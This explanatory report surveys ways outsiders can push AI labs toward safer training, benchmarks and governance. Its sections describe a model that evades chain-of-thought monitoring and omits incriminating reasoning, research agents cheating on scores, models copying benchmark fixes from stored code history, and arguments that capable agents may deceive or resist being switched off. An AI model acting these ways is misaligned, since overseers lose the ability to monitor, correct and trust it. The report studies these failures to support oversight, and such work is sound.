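According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI has also written down the main restraint, that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. It is one of the early guidelines for reinforcement learning in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026. A lab can break this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training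 of recent OpenAI models. Redwood, a safety research group outside OpenAI, mostly agreed with the company's analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability.

### Why restraint was not enough

The readability of models' reasoning has still declined. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI said these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is reassuring only if the monitor detects misbehaviour as well as it did with Sol, which is in doubt. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the system card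 for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that it is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

Part of the dispute concerns Astra's design. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI had made a change that lets models think for longer before writing each piece of text. This seems to make them more capable and may make their reasoning less transparent. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other labs copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability". Both men had signed the 2025 paper.

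OpenAI's later research suggests that the design is only one cause. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over the reasoning it does write. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but Pachocki concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

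This changes what the 2025 paper's proposal would require. Hiding the reasoning from graders puts a lab at little disadvantage, so one lab can do it alone. If the decline comes from better pretraining and more efficient designs, a lab can prevent it only by giving up capability that its rivals will use. By the test in the earlier section on competition, companies would probably have to make that change together. Others doubt that even a joint change would be enough. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* questioned the industry's reliance on readable reasoning, arguing that "detection is not prevention". OpenAI also says that Astra's results show the need for ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

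### Machines that are uncertain what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks labs should stop giving machines fixed objectives. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argues that any objective people write down will leave something out, and that a capable machine will sacrifice whatever was left out to achieve the objective. He wants machines to try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, and to treat human behaviour as evidence about them.

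*The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, shows why this could make a machine accept correction. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2. If it first lets the owner decide, and the owner always judges correctly, the owner will block the action if it is bad, so the expected value is 6. The machine therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone.

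People make mistakes, though. If the owner decides wrongly with probability e, letting the owner decide is worth

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e

This is better than acting at once only while e is below 0.4. If the machine becomes 95% sure that the action is good, the limit falls to 0.05. In this example, the machine defers only while the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. Critics object to Russell's approach in general on the grounds that a machine that has learned enough, or believes it has, will stop deferring. Russell replies that deference then matters less if the machine really has learned what people want, and that designers must keep it from ruling out people's true preferences at the start. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it won't rule them out.

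The approach has produced working systems, though on a small scale. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues published AssistanceZero, an assistant that helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without being shown the plan. It has to infer the goal, one of more than 10^400 possibilities, from the person's actions. In a trial, it reduced the number of actions human players needed.

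A lab could not easily train a chatbot with this method. The house-building assistant relies on a defined set of goals and a model of how players pursue them, and a general assistant would need equivalents of both for everything a person might want. No public test shows that the method beats ordinary preference learning in a frontier model, and preference learning already provides some of the benefit at low cost.

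*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah, Russell and colleagues, replies to this last point. Preference learning first fixes a reward and then maximises it. An assistant that keeps learning as it acts can choose which questions to ask and delay irreversible steps until they are answered. Russell also expects the market to help. In his example, a household robot cooks the family cat for dinner, and the news ruins the whole industry. This gives firms a good reason to be careful with products whose failures make headlines, but it does little to prevent harms that nobody traces to their source.

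### An AI that explains instead of acting

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, objects to building AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that a highly capable agent may come to protect itself or deceive people as a means to almost any goal. They propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are.

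Such a system could also guard an agent made by someone else. Before each action, it would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of them harmful, and the guard catches 95% of harmful actions but also blocks 2% of harmless ones. The guard would block about 20 harmless actions and have a 95% chance of stopping the harmful one. A lab could measure how often the guard blocks harmless actions before it commits to anything.

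In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to develop the idea. It started with about $30 million in donations, roughly what OpenAI was taking in every half day by the end of that year. No publicly known Scientist AI has abilities comparable to those of a frontier lab's models, and no frontier lab is known to have replaced its main training method with this one.

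Labs have a commercial reason to keep building agents, since customers pay for software that completes tasks. Even a system that only answers questions can become part of an agent, if someone repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve a goal and carries out the answers. Bengio and his co-authors accept that people could misuse the system this way and would need rules to prevent it. They answer the commercial objection by saying that a lab can keep its agents and add the guard, and that a Scientist AI would be valuable for research in its own right. The guard is much the easier of the two proposals to persuade a lab to adopt, because the lab doesn't have to abandon anything. Whether it would work depends on how well it can estimate harm from actions more sophisticated than any in its data.

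### Who is in a position to propose

Hardly anyone outside a few companies can test an idea on a leading model. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of people with new doctorates in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* looked at notable models instead of the largest ones, and found that companies produced nearly 90% of them in 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

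Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, had warned of the consequences in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). Modern AI depends on data and computing power that a few companies control, so universities need those companies' money or equipment to take part. She argued that this discourages researchers from asking questions that threaten the companies' business, and compared the companies' influence with the American military's influence over science during the Cold War. The shares of models and graduates show how few people could check a lab's claim that a safer method is too expensive, though they cannot prove that research has become less critical.

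The usual view is that people inside labs see problems first and have the means to fix them, and much of this is true. Both methods that labs adopted came largely from their own researchers, and nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered that its graders were reading the chain of thought. The 2025 paper on readable reasoning had 41 authors, 22 of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

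But a lab can fire insiders. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the paper's two lead authors, and Jasmine Wang, another author, later joined OpenAI, where they raised concerns about the readability of its models. The company fired all three around the start of October 2026. According to Understanding AI, Korbak and Balesni said the company had objected to their contacts with outside safety organisations, and Wang said it had accused her of reading an executive's email. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They disputed this in an open letter. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Redwood's review of the grading accident suggests a partial remedy, in which a lab's own staff investigate a problem and an outside group examines their evidence.

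### Letting AI propose the methods

AI systems may soon increase the number of proposed training methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment, carried out largely at Anthropic, with agents based on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model. The agents tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and a tendency to hide uncertainty. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

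A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80% of the gap on three tests and 5% on a fourth has an ordinary average of 61% but a geometric mean of 40%. The evaluators also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

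The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a production model. In 60 hours they closed 65% of the gap on the same ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

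Chen and colleagues compared automated methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the ideas covered. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. For deception, Anthropic compares a score of 85% for Claude with 20% for people, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. Claude's advantage over the best human proposal was 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat these results as a direct comparison between agents and people. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

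Agents also cheated in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most cases because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. If later models stop doing so, automated research will become harder to trust. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where no test can score the work, automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a lab confident in an unsafe model.

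This gives outsiders a cheaper way to develop a proposal when a fault does have good tests. Anthropic has released the software. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the hardware for training.

### A checklist for a proposal

Someone who takes a method to a lab will have a better chance with these four things:

1. A cost measured at scale. Test the method on at least two sizes of model and report how the cost changes between them, since a lab will want to know what happens at a third, much larger size. Include running costs as well as lost performance. Anthropic's study did not test whether its improvements survive a long period of further reinforcement learning, and a lab will ask about that too.
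2. A drop-in implementation. Constitutional AI replaced one source of labels and left most of the training process as it was. A method that changes only the data, the reward or the grader needs one team's consent, while a new design may need the whole company's.
3. A failure the lab already admits. OpenAI has acknowledged sycophancy and the decline in Astra's monitorability in writing, so a proposer need not spend the first meeting arguing that they exist. The same goes for confident guessing, which many benchmarks reward.
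4. A named owner inside. This person needs access to the training process and enough authority to get computing time for a trial. Because people leave or lose their jobs, ask for a second name as well, and for a written record of what result would lead the lab to adopt the method.

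## Changing the benchmarks that labs compete on

An outsider who cannot persuade a lab to change its training may still be able to change the benchmarks it competes on. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Labs list their scores when they announce a model, and customers and journalists compare them. The team building the next model then aims for a higher score, and researchers keep whichever data and methods raise it. Changing the scoring rule changes which methods raise the score, so labs have a reason to adopt different methods without anyone having to convince each lab separately.

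SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, went through most of these stages in 18 months. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and its scores became a standard part of launch announcements. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that by February 2026 every frontier model the company checked had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. This may have been accidental, since the problems come from public code that labs use as training data. The middle stage is harder to document because labs seldom publish their teams' targets.

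### Why guessing pays

Scoring rules can encourage every lab to build models that guess when they are unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models continue to state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests reward guessing. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". The paper examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth might still rate an admission below a fair answer that contained falsehoods.

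They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is how confident a model should be before it answers. A guess then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for a guess is above zero only when p, its chance of being right, exceeds t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A guess with a 50% chance of being right then scores 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on average, so the model does better by saying it doesn't know. A guess with an 80% chance scores 0.2 on average, so it is worth making.

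Some school and university entrance exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution and labs need not agree on one correct value of t. They also suggest adding the penalty to the tests that labs already compete on, because a separate honesty test has little effect when many other tests reward bluffing.

Two OpenAI models show the effect of the usual grading. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Accuracy was slightly higher for o4-mini, which answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

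The same article, published in *Nature*, tests whether a stated penalty would change which methods look attractive. The researchers took a simple remedy for false answers: the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and declines if they disagree. The table gives average scores without and with this check:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
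| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A lab would reject the check if it looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if it looked at the penalised score. The experiment does not show that any lab has behaved this way. The models were also so overconfident that, at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

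Grading is also only part of the cause. When a model first learns to predict text, it can't infer facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to invent at least 20% of birthdays at that stage. A better test can only reward labs for teaching the model, in later training, to admit when it doesn't know something.

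### Who has adopted penalties

The most prominent adopter is Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models. In November 2025 it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and ignores refusals, which amounts to setting t at 0.5. At launch, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

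The company has also added the test to its widely quoted Intelligence Index. According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total in version 5.0, and the non-hallucination rate counts for 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. If the index simply adds weighted percentages, the model gets 5 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its non-hallucination rate. If it then guesses at ten of the questions it had declined and gets half of them right, it gets 5.5 and 1.67. Its total falls from 7.5 to 7.17, whereas its score would have risen if only accuracy counted.

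Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the test in late 2025, The Decoder reported, while Artificial Analysis gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison is only suggestive, because Artificial Analysis revised the test in between and no public evidence links the improvement to the test. No frontier lab is known to have made a penalised score its headline figure, and none of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 paper is known to have switched to penalised scoring.

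One objection to penalties is that a model can keep its hallucination rate low by refusing nearly everything. In one edition of the Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined most questions, had the best rate, at 1%. The net score prevents this by giving zero to a model that always refuses. But with a penalty of 1, a model that knows a great deal can still bluff often and score well. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the net score despite its 88% hallucination rate.

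Another objection is that real users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so a lab could train a model to be careful only when the question mentions a penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of products that answer questions from a company's documents, avoids this by deducting 4 points for each error (t = 0.8) without mentioning the penalty in the questions. This measures how the products behave as sold, but it penalises those designed for users who would accept less certain answers. A test could report scores both with and without the penalty stated.

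The right penalty also varies, because an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. It is not certain that models can learn to follow a stated confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes several training methods that penalise errors, but says that they fix one level of caution for every user. An earlier attempt to teach models to follow a threshold given in the prompt did not produce distinct behaviour at different thresholds, and the paper proposes its own method for teaching this. Such research at least suggests that a scoring rule can spread from tests into training.

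### How developers can game a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Labs have treated a high ranking as an important prize. The votes resemble the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o flattering.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the Arena had let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

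This inflates scores even if all 27 versions are equally good. Suppose chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average, while the highest of three would be about 8 too high. In practice, versions differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the best is real, but readers can't tell how much from the published score.

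Private testing also gives developers data. About a fifth of all the Arena's contests went to Google's models and another fifth to OpenAI's, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They conclude that a developer can improve its ranking by learning what Arena voters ask and like, without making a generally better model.

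Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's own models appeared in few contests. The Arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness, saying any developer could submit more models. If every developer knew that, it answers part of the complaint about equal treatment. It doesn't answer the statistical complaint, because every score would be too high if all developers picked the best of 27 models. The Arena had also promised, in a policy published in December 2024, to show models at consistent rates, but Singh and colleagues say disparities continued.

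### How two coding tests decayed

Benchmarks can also lose their value when questions are faulty or answers leak. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from real software projects. A model is given a description of each bug and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated why.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. Others checked for fixes to different bugs. The audit covered only these difficult problems, but the flawed ones, about 82 in total, make up about 16% of the full set. An excellent programmer who had never seen the answers might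 therefore score no more than about 84%, and the leading models had nearly reached that score.

OpenAI also found that models had memorised answers. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact repair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

That recommendation lasted less than five months. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI audited the benchmark, software agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests let incomplete repairs pass.

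OpenAI was judging a test on which its rivals also compete, so independent checks are valuable. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The lower figure partly reflects the definition used, since a task that is too easy is still solvable. The writer had reported the problem to the test's maintainers and received no reply.

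Models had also been finding the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from a project's stored history. Hyrax (2026) reports second-hand that when Cursor, a coding software company, sealed that history and restricted web access in an experiment, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

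### Safety scores that rise by themselves

A benchmark with sound questions and no leaks can still fail to redirect effort if models do better on it simply by becoming more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named their paper after the practice of presenting such gains as progress in safety. They measured how common the problem was in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and put them on a common scale.
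2. They used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of those tests that best separated the models. It accounted for 71% of the variation and gave each model one capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse.

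Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Some of their results were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Pleasing users | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Fairness in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
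| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A lab could therefore raise its ETHICS score just by training a larger model. The formula used for scoring can matter as much as the subject being tested. Of two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one had a 95.5% correlation with general capability and the other 20.1%. Labs also use tests in ways their makers did not intend. Google DeepMind reported a high score on one part of a bias test as a safety result, although the makers had included that part only for comparison.

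Correlation alone does not show whether a property is important or whether a test is good. The figures also describe 2024 models and can change once labs work on a problem. GPT-5, for example, is more capable than GPT-4o but less sycophantic because OpenAI trained it against sycophancy. More recent results on false answers support the distinction between ability and restraint. In an earlier 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis's ranking, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

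A safety test redirects effort only if general progress does not raise its score. If scores correlate strongly with general capability, labs will improve on the test anyway. If the correlation is negative, labs will probably get worse unless someone gives them a reason to work on the problem, so a new test can achieve the most in those cases.

### Building a test that lasts

1. **Try it on existing models.** Run the test on 20 or more models of varied ability and publish the correlation with capability, then repeat this every year. Have several experts attempt the questions too. OpenAI's first screening of SWE-bench used three engineers per problem and still missed many faults.
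2. **Hide most of the questions.** Write new ones instead of collecting them from the web, and seal off any source from which a model could copy during the test. Secrecy has a cost, since the LessWrong audit was possible only because the tasks were public. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the risks when a private organisation hides part of its evaluation. A sample of published questions and an outside auditor with access to the rest would reduce them.
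3. **Find an independent operator.** OpenAI ran the audits of the coding tests, and Cohere's staff led the study of the Arena. Both were useful, but each company had models in the contest. An operator should have no model of its own and should disclose what labs pay it.
4. **Report every submission.** Singh and colleagues want a ban on withdrawing scores, including those of private versions, and a public limit on how many versions a developer can test at once. They suggest three.
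5. **Schedule replacements.** Scores on SWE-bench Pro went from poor to nearly unusable in eight months, so a yearly update may be too slow. Keep some old questions alongside new ones of equal difficulty. If a model scores 80% on the old ones and 60% on the new, it has probably seen the answers.
6. **Attach it to something labs already report.** Hallucination tests have struggled to attract attention on their own, and a place in a popular index is worth more than a better test that nobody quotes. It also helps to publish a cheap method that raises the new score, as Kalai and colleagues did with their consistency check, so that a product team can see how to win.

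## Using staff pressure, boards and ownership

Employees, directors and shareholders can press a lab to change because it needs their work, their consent or their money. A new benchmark, by contrast, changes a lab's behaviour only if the lab wants a high score on it.

Employees have the most bargaining power when the company cannot easily replace them. Suppose a team threatens to resign unless its employer drops a contract worth $40 million. If finding replacements would take six months and each month's delay costs $10 million, refusing would cost the company $60 million, so it would lose less by giving in. If it could replace the team in three months, refusing would cost only $30 million. Resigning can also be expensive for employees, who usually give up unvested equity, meaning shares the company has promised them but will hand over only if they stay. At a fast-growing lab, these shares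 may be worth more than several years' salary.

### Four staff campaigns

| Campaign | Demand | Numbers | Response | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Leave a military AI project and never build technology for war | About 4,000 signatures | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI for weapons | Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Altman's dismissal, OpenAI, 2023 | Reinstate him and replace the board | Nearly all of 770 employees | OpenAI did most of this within five days | Altman still runs the company |
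| "Right to Warn", mainly OpenAI, 2024 | Freedom to criticise, anonymous channels, no retaliation | 13 signatures, six of them anonymous | OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement terms | California made anonymous channels compulsory |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | A managed pace for frontier AI development | More than 1,100 signatures at launch | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Too early to tell |

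Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 5% of Google's workforce signed a letter against it, and about a dozen employees resigned. Machine-learning engineers were scarce, and Google's contract was small. It was reportedly worth $9 million at first, and even the $250 million a year that some managers hoped for would have been about 0.2% of its parent company's revenue. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that excluded weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The military continued the programme with other suppliers.

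Google responded more harshly to later protests. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. Google fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, and kept the contract. It had already laid off 12,000 staff in one round, which gave employees reason to think they could be replaced. In February 2025, citing global competition in AI, Google removed the pledge's exclusions for weapons and surveillance from its principles after six years and eight months. Nothing outside Google bound it to the pledge, and many of the employees who had won it had left.

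"Right to Warn", a letter signed by 13 people in June 2024, gets credit for a change that OpenAI had already made. The company had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel equity they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking shares that made up most of his family's wealth. The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024, and within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce them. Kokotajlo's refusal and the leaked document had led OpenAI to meet the letter's first demand before the letter appeared. The letter probably had more effect on legislators, since its other demands included anonymous reporting channels.

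Two of the companies that *Pacing the Frontier* was aimed at endorsed it, which none of the other campaigns achieved. But endorsing a slower pace for the whole industry requires little of a lab until its competitors also slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI, concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but thinks the industry must do the rest of pacing together. The signatories could better judge their success by whether a lab names a model it would hold back and the person who would decide.

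Numbers alone therefore explain little about why campaigns succeed. The most successful campaign in the table was the one to bring back Altman, in which employees' demand matched their financial interests.

### What an employee can do, and what the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law protecting people who report dangers at AI labs. It bars developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations from punishing a covered employee for reporting a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. To be protected, the employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but is still protected if it turns out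 to be wrong.

Someone with a concern can take these steps in order:

1. **Raise it with a person who can fix it.** Put in writing which decision is wrong, what the evidence is and what should happen instead. Several colleagues who sign one memo are harder to dismiss than one.
2. **Keep a record.** Note the date of each report, who received it and what they replied. Take legal advice before copying any company file, because a breach of confidentiality gives the company a separate reason for dismissal. OpenAI gave a reason of this kind, which is disputed, for firing Korbak, Balesni and Wang.
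3. **Go to the board.** SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous channel, to update the person who used it every month, and to pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. Anyone whom the report accuses is left out.
4. **Use a protected outside channel.** Under SB 53 this means the attorney general or a federal authority. The act does not protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside safety organisation.
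5. **Leave.** Read the exit agreement before signing it, and find out which shares depend on it. A former employee can speak more freely but no longer sees what the company is doing.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This demanding standard matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation.

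But the act's definitions are narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most product staff. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. An engineer who thought that ChatGPT's April 2025 update flattered distressed users would have had no claim under the act. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but flattering users is not in itself illegal.

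Nobody can yet say how well SB 53 works in practice. The attorney general's first annual summary of reports is due from January 2027.

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of security vulnerabilities and of dangers that break no existing law. It would also stop employers from using arbitration agreements to keep cases out of court. A stock-market listing also gives staff some protection, because federal law already shields employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. If a listed lab told investors that it always ran a certain safety test, an employee who knew that it did not could report the misleading statement without having to prove any danger to the public.

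### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

An employee who takes a concern to the board needs to know whom the directors answer to. Both companies are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told her Twitter's directors could not have turned down such a high offer just because they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right one.

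The form gives directors permission more than it compels them. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and courts will accept almost any informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. Members of the public have no right to sue under it, even though the company exists partly for their benefit. This makes it important who appoints the directors:

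| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI until October 2025 | The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors | Formally nobody, apart from the state attorneys general who supervise charities |
| OpenAI since then | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors | The Foundation can remove them, and the attorneys general can enforce conditions they negotiated |
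| Anthropic since its listing | A trust chooses three, shareholders choose three, and the trust nominates a seventh with the consent of a board committee | The founders and a majority of shareholders can dissolve the trust |

The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single special share, called Class T, which carries the right to elect directors but pays nothing. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive and has to work through the directors it elects.

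The seventh director could therefore decide a serious dispute. Suppose the trustees want to delay a model's release and the founders do not. The trust can replace its own three directors with people who favour the delay. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the three seats that shareholders fill, so those directors will presumably side with them. The board then splits three to three. The trust needs the nominating committee's consent to remove the seventh director, and Ortutay reports that the founders are expected to control that committee. If the seventh director favours release, the trust loses four to three.

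Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the trust as electing a majority of the board because it counts the seventh director among the trust's. The trust can fill three of the seven seats (43%) without anyone's consent. Under the original design, it would eventually have chosen three of five directors (60%), according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

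### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's founders gave a nonprofit control of the company so that its directors could put the mission ahead of investors. On November 17, 2023, the directors used that control to fire Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and the board reversed its decision. Fortune (2026) adds that the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats and that prominent safety researchers later left.

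The employees had several reasons to object. Many admired Altman, and the board had explained very little. They also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Microsoft's offer meant few of them risked unemployment. The directors had the legal right to remove the chief executive, but they could not keep the company running without its staff.

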